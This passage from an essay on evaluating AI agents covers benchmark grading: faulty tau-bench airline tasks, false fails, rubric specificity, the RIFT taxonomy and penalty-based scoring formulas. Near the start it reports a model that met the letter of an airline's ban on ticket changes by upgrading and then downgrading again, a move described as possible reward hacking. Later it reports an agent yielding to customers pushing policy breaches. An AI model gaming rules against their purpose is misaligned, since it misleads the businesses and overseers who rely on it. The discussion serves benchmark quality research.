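Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* calls the upgrade route "insightful (and legitimate)", and adds that clever ways around a constraint could in other contexts count as reward hacking, which means gaming a rule or objective. The system card describes the same behavior less favorably, crediting the model with helpfulness but noting a gap between following the letter of instructions and their spirit.

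The paper by Yao and colleagues supports the customer, at least on the first loophole. In its opening example, an agent tells a customer that a basic economy ticket can't be changed, then offers to cancel it and book a new one because the customer bought it less than 24 hours ago. The paper presents this as the correct response, so the benchmark's makers did not mean the ban on changes to block every route to a new flight. Outside the 24 hours, and without insurance or another valid ground, the same cancellation would break the policy.

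The verdict on the upgrade route depends on why the airline has the rule. The table lists two possible reasons, on the assumption that a downgrade refunds the difference in fare.

| What the agent does | If the ban exists to make flexible tickets cost more | If the ban exists to keep passengers on their original flights |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | Acceptable, but loses a sale | Right |
| Upgrades the ticket and changes the flights | Right | Breach of intent |
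| Upgrades, changes the flights and downgrades again | Breach of intent | Breach of intent |

A grader cannot tell from the final database which reading is right, because it contains the same ticket whatever the airline's reason was. The grader would need the rule's purpose in writing, since even an expert who read the whole conversation would otherwise have to guess it. The grader would also need the record of the agent's steps, to check that each step met its conditions and that the customer agreed to the price.

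### Reading the logs of 50 airline tasks

A log is the full record of an agent's run, including its instructions, messages, tool calls and result. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used logs to check the 50 airline tasks in the original τ-bench. They ran 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, in the same simple scaffold.

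The researchers began with tasks that agents passed less than 5% of the time and tasks that more capable agents failed relatively often. They used these to write a procedure for LLM judges, who check whether the agent followed the written policy, whether it reasonably did what the customer wanted, and whether a fault in the task best explains the failure. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 applied the procedure to the logs, and the researchers then checked every task by hand.

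They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Eight had ambiguous instructions, eight had database or grading errors, and nine had stored answers that contradicted the policy. Of those nine answers, five required a cancellation that the policy forbids, three required compensation that the customer wasn't entitled to, and one required a forbidden change of destination. An agent that correctly refused any of these requests would fail only because the author had misapplied the benchmark's own rules and so did not expect a refusal.

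Kirgis and colleagues measured performance by pass^5, the chance that an agent succeeds on a task five times out of five. For an agent that passes cᵢ of its nᵢ runs on task i, the estimate over T tasks is:

pass^5 = (1/T) × Σ C(cᵢ, 5) / C(nᵢ, 5)

C(n, 5) is the number of ways to choose five runs from n. With exactly five runs, a task scores 1 if all five pass and 0 otherwise. Removing the 25 faulty tasks raised the average pass^5 across models from 20.8% to 40.0%.

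These two averages imply a pass^5 of about 1.6% on the removed tasks. Removing any 25 tasks with scores that low would have nearly doubled the average, even if those tasks were fair but very hard. The evidence that the tasks were faulty is therefore the manual check, not the doubling. The researchers also dropped the tasks instead of regrading them, so the study doesn't report how many good attempts the grader had rejected.

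The logs also showed differences between models that the scores did not. In 13 of the remaining tasks, the simulated customer pushes the agent to break the policy. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in roughly four times as often. This analysis would probably still miss the upgrade route, because it counts an action as a violation only if it contradicts a stated rule.

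### From fixed graders to misgraded work

These cases support a general argument about grading:

1. The author fixes the grader before the output exists.
2. Nobody can list every acceptable work product in advance.
3. Capable models produce acceptable work that the author did not imagine.
4. Therefore, the grader will mark some good work as bad.

The first premise holds for tests and reference answers, but only partly for written criteria. Under a criterion such as "the advice is sound", a judge can read an unexpected proposal and decide that it qualifies. But the judge makes that difficult decision only after the output exists, and another judge may decide differently.

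Authors also often adjust a grader using outputs from the models available at the time. For τ-bench, Yao and colleagues wrote each customer's instructions, ran a GPT-4 Turbo agent, read the log and reworded the instructions until they were certain only one outcome was possible. They acknowledge that tuning the tasks on one model may have introduced bias. GPT-4 Turbo passed 32.4% of the airline tasks, so its runs were unlikely to reveal approaches that only a much stronger model would find.

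The second premise is false for narrow tasks. The list of consents in the contract memo has 4,096 possible versions, and the task's author can grade every one. The premise is much more plausible for advice. Even the airline policy allows combinations that its author may not have considered. As written, it lets a basic economy customer upgrade to business and then cancel, since business customers can always cancel. The faults in τ-bench support the premise less than they seem to, because only the eight ambiguous tasks clearly allowed several reasonable outcomes, and many of the other faults were ordinary mistakes.

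Other studies suggest that benchmark authors overlook requirements as well as solutions. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), five LLM judges checked the rubrics of a medical benchmark. By majority vote, they found that the rubrics for 89.1% of the conversations lacked a criterion that the prompt implied. The judges agreed only slightly better than chance on which existing criteria were faulty, so the exact percentage deserves little weight. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) found that people changed their criteria as they read more outputs, and called this criteria drift. If people discover what they want partly by reading outputs, a rubric written beforehand will be incomplete.

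But an author can recognize an acceptable product without listing every one. "The customer ends up on a permitted flight and has agreed to the price" describes many outcomes. The argument holds only if the author also failed to find a description that covers the unexpected work, which happens often but not inevitably.

The airline case shows that the third premise holds for at least one model, and Anthropic's experience with checks on tool calls suggests that it holds more widely. Neither source gives a rate. Weaker models also produce outputs that benchmark authors did not expect, but theirs are more often bad work.

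So the conclusion holds for tasks with many acceptable answers, although it doesn't establish how much good work graders wrongly fail. The stronger claim that the problem grows as models improve could mean two things. Suppose a grader always fails 10% of good outputs and never passes a bad one.

| Share of outputs that are good | Share of all outputs wrongly failed | Share of failures that are wrong |
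|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 2% |
| 50% | 5% | 9% |
| 90% | 9% | 47% |

False fails make up a larger share of the failures in each row, even though the grader is no worse at judging good work. CORE-Bench's grading errors were discovered late, which fits this pattern. The stronger claim holds only if the 10% itself rises because better models do good work in less expected ways.

Nobody appears to have measured how often graders misjudge unexpected outputs in knowledge work. The nearest result comes from *SEC-bench Pro* (2026), which tests whether agents can produce inputs that trigger known security flaws. Its strict grader accepts an input only if it crashes the flawed program and the repaired version runs cleanly. GPT-5.5 correctly triggered 106 Linux flaws and 49 in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome, but the grader rejected its inputs for 56 of the Linux flaws and 31 of the V8 flaws. Such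 rejections fell mostly on the strongest agents and changed the ranking. A looser grader, which ran only the flawed program, credited the open-weight model Kimi-K2.5 with seven V8 flaws when it had triggered only two of the intended ones.

That is evidence that strong systems can receive most of the false fails. Many of these fails came from technical details, such as a harmless error code when the repaired program closed, so the pattern isn't evidence that imagination caused them.

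The τ-bench results also don't settle whether more capable models get more false fails. Kirgis and colleagues used capable agents' failures as a clue to which tasks were bad, so their selection partly assumes this pattern. In Anthropic's table, Opus 4.1 had the lowest original score but gained twice as much from the corrections as Sonnet 4.5. Stronger models may even get fewer false fails, because they may be better at guessing what a benchmark's author expects. The passes on broken SWE-Bench Pro tasks suggest that models sometimes guess correctly or have seen the answers.

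A direct test would give the same tasks to weak and strong models and have experts judge the outputs without knowing which model wrote them. Researchers would calculate, for each model, the share of outputs the experts called good that the grader failed. With 100 good outputs per model, the test could probably detect a rise from 5% to 15%, but not one from 5% to 8%.

### Revising the grader after reading transcripts

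Benchmark makers can read the logs, also called transcripts, and correct the grader. Anthropic recommends this and doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read some transcripts. It also treats a 0% pass rate over many attempts as a likely sign of a broken task.

Revising a benchmark can fix its flaws. After the May 2026 changes to Terminal-Bench, each task was passed by at least one system. Sierra's *𝜏³-Bench* added corrections from Amazon's audit, and several from Anthropic, to the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Software can do some of the transcript reading needed to find flaws. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* reports that giving an LLM auditor full transcripts raised the share of known flaws it found on ScienceAgentBench from 83.3% to 91.7%. The gains were inconsistent on another benchmark, for which only summaries were available.

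Careful reviewers still disagree about what needs fixing. Kirgis and colleagues compared their list of faulty airline tasks with Amazon's:

| | Amazon: faulty | Amazon: sound |
|---|---|---|
| Kirgis and colleagues: faulty | 20 | 5 |
| Kirgis and colleagues: sound | 4 | 21 |

The two teams agreed on 41 of 50 tasks. A cautious benchmark maker would keep only the 21 tasks that both teams considered sound, while a lenient one would keep the 30 that at least one team considered sound. The LLM judges flagged more tasks than either team, with GPT-5 flagging 35 and Sonnet 4.5 flagging 33.

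Reading only one system's transcripts can also bias the scores. Suppose two systems each do good work on 80 of 100 tasks, and the grader wrongly fails 10 good outputs from each, so both score 70. If the benchmark's makers read only the first system's failures and revise the grader to accept its unusual solutions, its score rises to 80, while the second system's stays at 70 unless its rejected solutions are similar.

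Something like this may have affected the corrected airline scores, since Anthropic made the corrections and the model whose loopholes it had studied gained the most. That model could equally have deserved its gains, if the original grading had wrongly failed it most often. Scores for other companies' models on the same corrected tasks would help distinguish the two explanations.

In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024), participants were more inclined to add criteria about formatting and readability after seeing outputs. They may have realized what mattered to them or reacted to peculiarities of those outputs. Testing the revised criteria on outputs from other models would help here too. Benchmark makers can reduce favoritism by sampling transcripts from every system, hiding the systems' names and reading passes as well as failures.

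Revision also breaks comparisons with older scores. The makers can regrade stored outputs if only the grader has changed, but if the instructions or the policy have changed, they have to run every model again, and some of the old models may no longer be available. Revision also affects systems unevenly. Most of the systems rerun after Terminal-Bench was revised scored higher, and the largest gain was 12.1%, for Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code.

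Different versions of a benchmark can then circulate under one name. OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page, which compares companies that host models, listed GPT-5.1 first on the airline tasks in November 2026 with 80.0%. That is above Opus 4.5's score on the original tasks (70.1%) but below its score on the corrected ones (87.8%), so the ranking of the two models depends on which Opus 4.5 score is used.

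## How specific a rubric criterion should be

Rubric writers have to choose how specific to make each criterion. "Analyses the risks well" covers every good answer, including those the writer didn't anticipate, but graders will often disagree about whether a memo meets it. They will rarely disagree about "Names contracts 3, 7 and 11 and cites clause 12.4", but that criterion fails a good memo that quotes the clause without giving its number.

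### One criterion at three levels

Suppose that clause 12.4 of the bank loan in the contract memo task lets the bank demand immediate repayment if the company is sold without the bank's written consent. The loan also allows the company to repay early. The rubric's author could write the criterion about the loan in three ways:

- Loose: the memo gives sound advice about the bank loan.
- Middle: the memo recommends a workable step that will leave the bank unable to demand repayment because of the sale.
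- Tight: the memo advises asking the bank for written consent before the sale and cites clause 12.4.

Four invented memos deal with the loan differently. Memo A advises getting the bank's written consent before the sale and cites clause 12.4. Memo B advises repaying the loan on the day of the sale with money from the buyer. Memo C advises asking for written consent and cites the clause, but adds that the sale can go ahead if the bank hasn't replied within ten days. Memo D says that the loan carries risks which the company should manage carefully with its lender. Memos A and B give good advice. Memo C is dangerous because the bank's silence isn't written consent, and Memo D is too vague to use.

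Two graders apply each version of the criterion:

| Memo | Loose | Middle | Tight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, good | pass, pass | pass, pass | pass, pass |
| B, good | pass, pass | pass, fail | fail, fail |
| C, bad | pass, fail | fail, fail | pass, pass |
| D, bad | pass, fail | fail, fail | fail, fail |
| Memos on which the graders agree | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Correct verdicts | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

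Under the loose criterion, one grader overlooks the ten-day rule in memo C and gives memo D credit for mentioning risk. Under the middle criterion, one grader fails memo B without checking whether the loan allows early repayment. Under the tight criterion, the graders agree on every memo but make the most errors. They wrongly fail memo B, which needs no consent, and wrongly pass memo C because it contains everything the criterion requires.

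The result depends on which memos the systems write. If every memo resembled A or D, a grader using the tight criterion would make no mistakes. Let q be the share of good memos that take a route not listed in the tight criterion, and e the share of good memos that a grader wrongly fails under the loose one. The tight criterion produces fewer false fails whenever q is smaller than e.

But adding graders reduces only e. If three graders err independently and the majority decides, an e of 10% falls to 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. The value of q stays the same because all the graders share that error.

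### What tighter wording does to agreement

Studies of law exams support the first half of the trade-off. In one that Nagl describes, three examiners graded 15 answers to Thai bar-exam questions. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was .36, but .75 where the grading regulation was explicit. In a German mock exam, grades spread over 5.25 points in one group of graders and 2.94 points in a group that had a point scheme.

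LLM judges can agree even where the rules give them no guidance, so their agreement doesn't show that the rules settled the question. On points that the Thai regulation left open, 22 of 26 judges gave scores that matched or came close to the majority reading of the three examiners. None reproduced the minority reading, which was also defensible.

A detailed list of criteria may also add little once the judge has a reference answer. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), LLM judges graded the same answers with a full rubric and then with only the reference answer. Their reliability was 0.880 with the rubric and 0.888 with only the reference answer. On the questions that separated strong writers from weak ones, the gap between writers was as wide without the rubric as with it.

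However, an official answer is very specific and usually follows one line of reasoning. In BenGER, the benchmark of German legal reasoning, the judge had a reference solution. Nagl reports that the judge disagreed with the human graders most about presentation and about results reached by other lines of reasoning.

Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, tested whether clearer wording improves grading or only makes judges agree. They had a language model split existing rubrics into 75 smaller criteria, and five judges from three companies applied these to a sample of texts. The model then rewrote the 23 criteria on which the judges disagreed most, using the disputed cases as a guide. As a control, it rewrote 23 other criteria in the same way. Han and Kim set their hypotheses before the evaluation and never used human ratings to choose or edit a criterion.

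On SummEval, a set of news summaries with expert ratings, rewriting the disputed criteria raised agreement among the judges (alpha) by 0.069 over the original rubric and by 0.074 over the control. Agreement with the experts changed by −0.007 (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.021), so any improvement was probably small. On two other datasets, HealthBench and a set of chat conversations, neither kind of agreement met Han and Kim's standard for improvement. On all three datasets, rewriting the disputed criteria left the judges slightly further from the human ratings than rewriting the control criteria did, but each difference was small enough to be due to chance.

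This is good evidence that a rise in agreement doesn't prove a rubric is better. Clarification may still be useful, because the editing model had no information about what the experts valued. An expert who rewrites a disputed criterion can add that information.

### RIFT: eight ways a rubric fails

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) presents RIFT, a taxonomy of rubric failures. Its first version, from April 2026, drew on 85 rubrics from five sources. Experts made 255 annotations, an average of three per rubric, and described faults that the existing labels missed. GPT-5.2 was instructed to merge similar labels when proposing changes, and the experts reviewed its proposals.

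The taxonomy has eight failure modes of three kinds. Reliability failures make grades inconsistent. Content validity failures mean the rubric covers the wrong things or omits necessary ones. Consequential validity failures make the scores less useful even if each criterion is clear. The examples below are condensed from the taxonomy.

| Failure mode | Kind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Reliability | A summary must be "clear and sufficiently detailed", with no explanation of either term |
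| Non-atomic | Reliability | One 10-point item covers accuracy, concision and three other qualities |
| Ungrounded | Reliability | The totals of 30 invoices must be correct, but the grader has no list of correct totals |
| Misaligned or rigid | Content validity | A haiku about winter must include five academic citations |
| Missing criteria | Content validity | The task asks for a 200-word email with a subject line, but the rubric covers only tone and grammar |
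| Hackable | Consequential validity | A recommendation earns full marks for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not |
| Low signal | Consequential validity | A database query earns points for being helpful and having a suitable tone |
| Redundant | Consequential validity | Three items reward clear writing in different words |

Under RIFT's definitions, a criterion can be neither subjective nor rigid. A vague term doesn't make a criterion subjective if the rubric explains the term with examples, a threshold or a decision rule, and a strict requirement isn't rigid if the task itself imposes it. The middle version of the bank criterion avoids both labels because it specifies what the advice has to achieve without prescribing a method.

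Aich and colleagues also checked how often annotators agreed on each label. The agreement percentages are all multiples of one-fifteenth, so each probably rests on 15 comparisons. One changed label would then move a percentage by almost seven points, so the percentages are too coarse to rank the modes by how easily annotators recognize them.

Human-written and synthetic rubrics tended to fail in opposite directions:

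| Failure mode | Human-written | Synthetic |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned or rigid | 63.2% (41% to 81%) | 20.0% (10% to 37%) |
| Subjective | 52.6% (32% to 73%) | 86.7% (70% to 95%) |

The percentages are consistent with samples of 19 human-written and 30 synthetic rubrics, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from those sizes. The difference probably arises because experts write a particular solution into the criteria, while models use vague words such as "comprehensive". Unless both groups cover the same tasks, some of the difference could also come from the tasks. A rubric can have both faults in different criteria, and at least three of the 19 human-written rubrics must have had both.

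The label "misaligned or rigid" covers both misaligned rubrics, which grade the wrong task, and rigid ones, which demand a single method for the right task. The 63.2% figure therefore doesn't measure how many experts had excluded good alternatives. The later version of RIFT splits this label in two, drops "low signal" and adds a mode for badly chosen weights, for a total of nine modes.

The number of failures in a rubric correlated weakly with how often its grades disagreed with human preferences (r = 0.162), so the two share 2.6% of their variation (r²). If each of the 85 rubrics counted once, a correlation that small could easily be chance. A simple count also treats a repeated criterion about clear writing the same as a criterion for the wrong task, so it may be a poor measure of how much the failures harm grading. RIFT is useful for describing faults, but these results don't show that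 a rubric with fewer failure labels grades better.

Aich and colleagues later tested whether such faults can be detected before anyone uses the rubric. They took 60 expert-written rubrics and had a language model damage them in known ways. To make a criterion rigid, for instance, it added a phrase, format or method that the task did not require. Five simulated experts, all played by GPT-5.5, then judged whether each criterion was essential. The content validity ratio summarizes their votes:

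CVR = (nₑ − N/2) / (N/2)

Here N is the number of experts and nₑ is the number who call the criterion essential. Four votes out of five give a CVR of 0.6. The average CVR fell by about 0.34 each time another quarter of the criteria became rigid, so the simulated experts noticed needless requirements.

Asking a model to name the fault worked less well. Claude Opus 4.8 identified the right one in 56.7% of cases and recognized only 18% of the undamaged rubrics as sound. A statistical classifier that used CVR and 16 other measures reached 75.0%, but it compared each damaged rubric with the undamaged original, which an author checking a new rubric doesn't have.

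### Sadler's argument against preset criteria

Better wording can't solve the whole problem if some aspects of quality are impossible to list in advance. Sadler (2009), in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading*, argues that this is true of essays, designs and other complex student work. His argument has four main steps:

1. Any usable list of criteria is a selection. Published rubrics for essays commonly contain 6 to 12 criteria, but Sadler once collected more than 50 from existing lists and could have added others.
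2. Teachers apply the same selection to every piece of work, so some work will have important features that no criterion covers.
3. Some features resist description. An experienced teacher may recognize them without being able to put them into words, so they can't appear on a list.
4. Quality also depends on how features combine. Six criteria form 15 pairs and 42 larger combinations, and a typical rubric scores none of them.

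Sadler concludes that a teacher can follow a rubric perfectly and still reach the wrong grade. He calls this indeterminacy and distinguishes it from vagueness, which more information could fix. He thinks adding criteria doesn't help, because dividing the judgment further makes it harder to see how the work fits together as a whole.

Sadler describes the dilemma of a teacher who finds a decisive quality in a student's work that isn't among the listed criteria. Counting it breaks the promise to students that only those criteria matter, but ignoring it produces a grade the teacher believes is wrong. Many teachers respond by changing the scores on the listed criteria until the total matches their overall impression. Sadler also observes that teachers often agree on a grade while differing substantially on the individual criteria.

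The contract memo could raise the same problem. One memo might meet every criterion but scatter its advice so badly that the lawyer can't tell what to do first. Another might miss a minor criterion but present its advice as a list of calls to make, in the right order. A benchmark maker is freer than a teacher to add a criterion for this, because no student has relied on the old rubric.

*A critical review of the arguments against the use of rubrics* (Panadero and Jonsson, 2020), the main published reply to these criticisms, examined 93 passages from 27 publications and found that the evidence behind the criticisms was mostly neither direct nor strong. Several critics relied on anecdotes or personal experience. Sadler's paper is open to this objection, because he developed his observations in conversations with academics and does not report how often rubrics misgrade work.

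Panadero and Jonsson also object that many critics assume rubrics are only for final grades. According to the Chartered College of Teaching's *Revitalising rubrics*, which summarizes their review, the remaining criticisms largely disappear when teachers use rubrics to help students improve. That defence hardly applies to benchmarks, which use rubrics to produce final scores.

Sadler himself excludes from the argument work whose quality consists entirely of measurable performance, such as a solution judged only on whether it works, how efficiently it runs and how it handles hard cases. The argument applies to the advice but not to the list of three contracts.

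Sadler's case for holistic grading, in which the grader judges the work as a whole, is less convincing. He thinks it can be more accurate because it takes in more of the work, but a grader who takes in more may also respond to more irrelevant features. Sadler acknowledges that holistic grades shift with fatigue, the quality of the previous essay and what the teacher knows about the student. He also accepts that there is no independent measure of the true grade, so his claim is hard to test. JudgmentBench comes closer to testing it by having lawyers both score legal work against rubrics and compare it side by side.

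A rubric can cover unforeseen qualities if it includes a broad criterion such as "the lawyer could safely act on this memo". That answers much of Sadler's second step, but graders will again disagree about how to apply such a loose criterion. Nagl suggests limiting the effect of that disagreement by reserving a small part of the score, for instance up to a tenth, for overall quality or an unforeseen but sound solution. The grader would have to give a written reason for awarding it.

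### Atomic criteria

An atomic criterion tests one thing. The criterion "Names the three contracts, explains why each needs consent and says whom to contact first" tests several. If a memo does all of this except explain why the software licence needs consent, one grader may fail it for the omission and another may pass it because it meets most of the criterion. Separate criteria let both graders record the same omission.

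Splitting a bundled criterion also reduces the effect of small grading mistakes. Suppose a memo meets all five parts of a bundled criterion, and each grader independently misses any given part 5% of the time. Each grader then passes the memo 77% of the time (0.95⁵), so two graders agree on the verdict only 65% of the time. If the parts are separate criteria, the graders agree on each one 90.5% of the time.

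The higher figure doesn't always mean a more reliable result. If the memo must meet all five criteria to pass, a grader still passes it only 77% of the time. Surge AI's tax benchmark has the same problem, because an attempt must meet every criterion on a short rubric.

Experiments on splitting criteria have had mixed results. Nagl finds that graders agree better on yes-or-no verdicts than on partial credit or finer scales, though partly because coarser verdicts discard information. When Han and Kim presented rubrics as lists of smaller criteria, before any rewriting, alpha among the judges fell slightly, from 0.577 to 0.556 on the news summaries and from 0.375 to 0.358 on HealthBench. On four US law exams that Nagl reviews, GPT-5 tracked the professors' grades better with a detailed rubric than without one, but asking it to score each element separately brought no further improvement.

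Splitting a criterion can also remove a connection that matters. Suppose a rubric has one criterion for mentioning the software licence and another for giving the deadline of 1 March. A memo that mentions the licence but gives 1 March as the deadline for the warehouse lease could meet both. The single criterion "Gives 1 March as the deadline for the software licence" would catch this error, and it is still atomic because it tests one fact.

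Splitting the tight bank criterion into "advises asking for written consent" and "cites clause 12.4" would not help memo B, which would fail both.

### Making room for other routes

A criterion can name the result the advice should achieve instead of the method, as the middle version of the bank criterion does. The grader then has to judge whether an unfamiliar method would succeed, and the two graders of memo B disagreed about this. The rubric's author can reduce such disagreement by adding facts for the grader, such as the clause that permits early repayment. This takes more work, and the author can supply only the facts that seem relevant when writing the rubric.

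Some questions, such as when to approach the landlord, have no single right answer. For these, Nagl recommends giving credit for the argument, whichever answer it supports. This principle comes partly from German examination law, which forbids examiners to mark a defensible and consistently argued solution as wrong. The criterion could require the memo to recommend a time and to weigh the risk of delay against the risk of news spreading. However, graders will agree less about whether a memo has weighed these risks than about whether it recommends waiting.

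Adding "or equivalent" is quicker. "Advises asking for written consent before the sale, or an equivalent step" no longer excludes memo B automatically. But graders may then disagree about what counts as equivalent. One might accept only other ways of getting the bank's agreement, while another might accept anything that removes the danger. The criterion could define the term by its purpose, as in "or another step that leaves the bank unable to demand repayment". It would then be a criterion about results, with one example.

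LLM judges may apply such a clause too narrowly. They preferred the majority reading in the Thai study, which gives some reason for concern, although the examiners there disagreed about the same answer, not about a different route. Nagl found no automatic grader of legal answers that had been tested with alternative solutions, so no one has measured how often judges accept them.

Listing the acceptable alternatives preserves the most agreement between graders. A rubric could accept either written consent before the sale or repayment on the day of the sale, and graders would have little trouble applying it. But they would still wrongly fail a memo that recommends waiting two months, until the company has paid off the loan on its normal schedule. Adding that option to the list would fix this case, but not the cases of other valid answers that the list omits.

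An accepted alternative can also make other criteria irrelevant. Suppose choosing a way to deal with the bank is worth four points and drafting the request for consent is worth six. Marking memo B out of ten penalizes it for omitting a request it doesn't need, but marking it out of four gives it full marks for less work. Nagl discusses the same problem in exams and recommends separate criteria for each route, weighted so that equally good work can earn equal credit.

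If an answer takes a route that nobody listed, Nagl would have the judge flag it and leave the decision to a human examiner. This can take a lot of expert time. In one calculus exam, automatic grading matched human accuracy only when people graded about 70% of the items. A benchmark could probably send experts a smaller share if it sent only the answers that take unfamiliar routes, but the judge would have to recognize them.

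These remedies lower agreement between graders, but not all of the added disagreement is error. When two verdicts on a memo are both defensible, graders forced to choose one can reasonably differ, which looks like unreliability. Nagl cites a study of such cases in which LLM judges selected for matching single forced labels performed up to 31% worse. Recording a set of acceptable verdicts would distinguish reasonable differences from mistakes.

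### Testing the wording before use

Sadler proposes treating a set of criteria as sufficient only if nobody can find or write an outstanding piece of work that falls short of excellent on some of them, or a mediocre piece that does well on all of them. No rubric for a complex task is likely to pass this test completely, but searching for counterexamples shows which criteria to change.

Nagl recommends similar checks for LLM judges. A defensible alternative should keep its credit, padding shouldn't raise the score, and removing a decisive reason should lower it. *RubricCraft* (2026), a study of spreadsheet grading, measures how often a grader fails work that is nearly complete or that differs from the reference only in cells the task didn't require changing. It also reports agreement with human judgments and the stability of repeated grades.

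An author could test the bank criterion on memos B and C before any system attempts the task. Memo B would fail the tight version and memo C would pass it, and adding graders would not change either result.

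## Weights, penalty items and total scores

After a grader decides which criteria a memo meets, a formula turns those verdicts into a score. Two benchmark makers can agree on every verdict and still rank the same memos in opposite orders if they weight the criteria or penalize errors differently.

### The standard formula

For a rubric with penalty items, the standard formula is:

score = (points earned − penalty points) / positive points available

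The denominator leaves out the penalties, so a memo that meets every positive criterion and incurs no penalties scores 100%. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes open-source grading software that applies this formula and limits the result to between 0 and 1. If each criterion is either met or unmet, the upper limit has no effect, because no memo can earn more than all the positive points. The lower limit matters much more, because a memo's penalties can exceed the points it earns.

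HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, uses the same formula with a different cut-off. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), which introduced a Chinese medical benchmark, 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points.

*OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces part of one rubric. The user has a sore neck from leaning over a phone and wants to fix their posture. Three of the criteria are, in condensed form:

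| Points | Criterion |
|---|---|
| +9 | Gives direct instruction on relieving the strain and improving posture |
| +6 | Suggests texting less and calling more |
| −5 | Does not advise seeing a professional if symptoms worsen or numbness develops |

If these three criteria were the whole rubric, an answer that gives posture advice and the warning but doesn't mention calls would score 9/15, or 60%. An answer that gives posture advice and mentions calls but leaves out the warning would score (15 − 5)/15, or 67%. The answer without the safety warning scores higher because the physician assigned more points to the tip about calls than to the penalty for omitting the warning. The full rubric has other criteria that could reverse this order, but in any total like this, a strength can offset an unrelated fault.

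OpenAI still uses HealthBench, now alongside HealthBench Professional. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* reports that GPT-5.5 Instant, released in May 2026, performs about as well as the company's latest frontier models on an aggregate of health evaluations. Readers can't tell from the aggregate whether the model improved by meeting more criteria or by getting fewer penalties.

### Four scores for two memos

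Suppose the rubric for the contract memo awards up to 16 points: 6 for naming the three contracts, 4 for the advice about the bank, and 3 each for the advice about the lease and the software licence. It subtracts 3 points for each clause the memo misstates.

A short memo that only names the contracts and handles the bank well earns 10 points and contains no errors. A thorough memo earns all 16 points but adds a summary of all twelve contracts that misstates three clauses.

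| Treatment of errors | Short memo | Thorough memo |
|---|---|---|
| 3 points off for each misstated clause | 62.5% | 43.75% |
| 3 points off once, however many clauses are wrong | 62.5% | 81.25% |
| Accuracy is a gate, so any misstated clause means zero | 62.5% | 0% |

The rubric takes 3 points off the thorough memo whatever its errors are, but the right treatment depends on what they concern. If the memo gives wrong renewal dates for three minor contracts, the lawyer is still better off with it than with the short memo, because it tells her what to do about the lease and the licence. If one of the errors concerns the bank's right to demand repayment, the short memo is safer.

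The ranking also depends on the size of the penalty. If the rubric deducts p points for each misstated clause, the thorough memo scores (16 − 3p)/16 and beats the short one only when p is below 2. An author who chooses between a penalty of 1 and a penalty of 3 also decides which memo scores higher, probably without having either memo in mind.

### The cut-off at zero

If a third memo earns 4 points and misstates six clauses, its score is (4 − 18)/16, or −87.5%. The cut-off raises this to zero, the same score a blank page gets.

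A blank page wastes some of the lawyer's time, but she could act on the incorrect memo and lose the company its loan. The cut-off also means that most of the errors don't affect the score. The second misstated clause already takes the memo below zero, so the other four change nothing.

A minimum score keeps a few very bad answers from dominating a benchmark's average. Without one, if a rubric has only 5 positive points and a 10-point penalty, a single bad answer can score −200% and cancel two perfect ones.

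Total scores depend on whether a benchmark cuts off negative scores at zero for each answer or only for the mean. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) explains that a single HealthBench conversation can score below zero and that only the mean is cut off. *EvidenceAgentBench* (Gumus, 2026) adopts HealthBench's formula for clinical research questions but cuts off each answer separately. If two answers score 80% and −50%, their mean is 15% under HealthBench's rule and 40% under Gumus's. A benchmark that cuts off each answer could also publish the share of answers that scored below zero, which would distinguish harmful work from missing work.

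### Why rubrics subtract points

If a rubric has only positive criteria, extra text can raise the score but never lower it. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of research reports on everyday and professional questions, has 4,014 criteria and no penalties, so a false statement that no criterion covers doesn't lower a report's score. Longer reports tended to score higher, though they may have done so because they were better. Length alone didn't determine the scores, since Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 wrote about the same amount of text and scored 6.9 points apart.

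A penalty for wrong statements discourages guessing. Suppose a correct statement about a clause earns 2 points. Without a penalty, a guess can only raise the score. If a wrong statement loses 3 points, a guess that is right with probability p gains 2p − 3(1 − p) points on average, which is positive only when p is above 60%. This threshold depends on both weights.

Penalties can also target particular harms. Gumus's agents search the medical literature and report what it shows about a treatment, and the rubrics compare their answers with recent systematic reviews by the research network Cochrane. Each rubric has 10 to 12 positive points and these five penalties:

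| Fault | Points |
|---|---|
| Citing a source that is invented or that the agent didn't retrieve | −6 |
| Citing an irrelevant source as support | −4 |
| Overstating how certain the evidence is | −3 |
| Recommending treatment for a specific patient, or advising outside the question | −3 |
| Refusing a harmless question | −2 |

Gumus made the penalties large on purpose. Stating the direction and size of the treatment's effect correctly earns 5 points, so the penalty for one invented source outweighs the credit for both. Such penalties can separate systems that would otherwise score alike. Gumus notes that in two commercial medical benchmarks, penalties for unsupported additions account for most of the difference between the leading models.

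An author could avoid negative numbers by awarding points for the absence of a fault. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) did this to HealthBench so that all criteria would work the same way. With P positive points and N penalty points, the formula becomes:

score = (points earned + penalties avoided) / (P + N)

The scores rose because the models avoided most of the faults. With a single 3-point penalty for misstating clauses in the contract memo, this formula gives the short memo 13/19 (68%) and the thorough one 16/19 (84%). A blank page gets 3/19 (16%) because it misstates no clauses.

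### How penalties misfire

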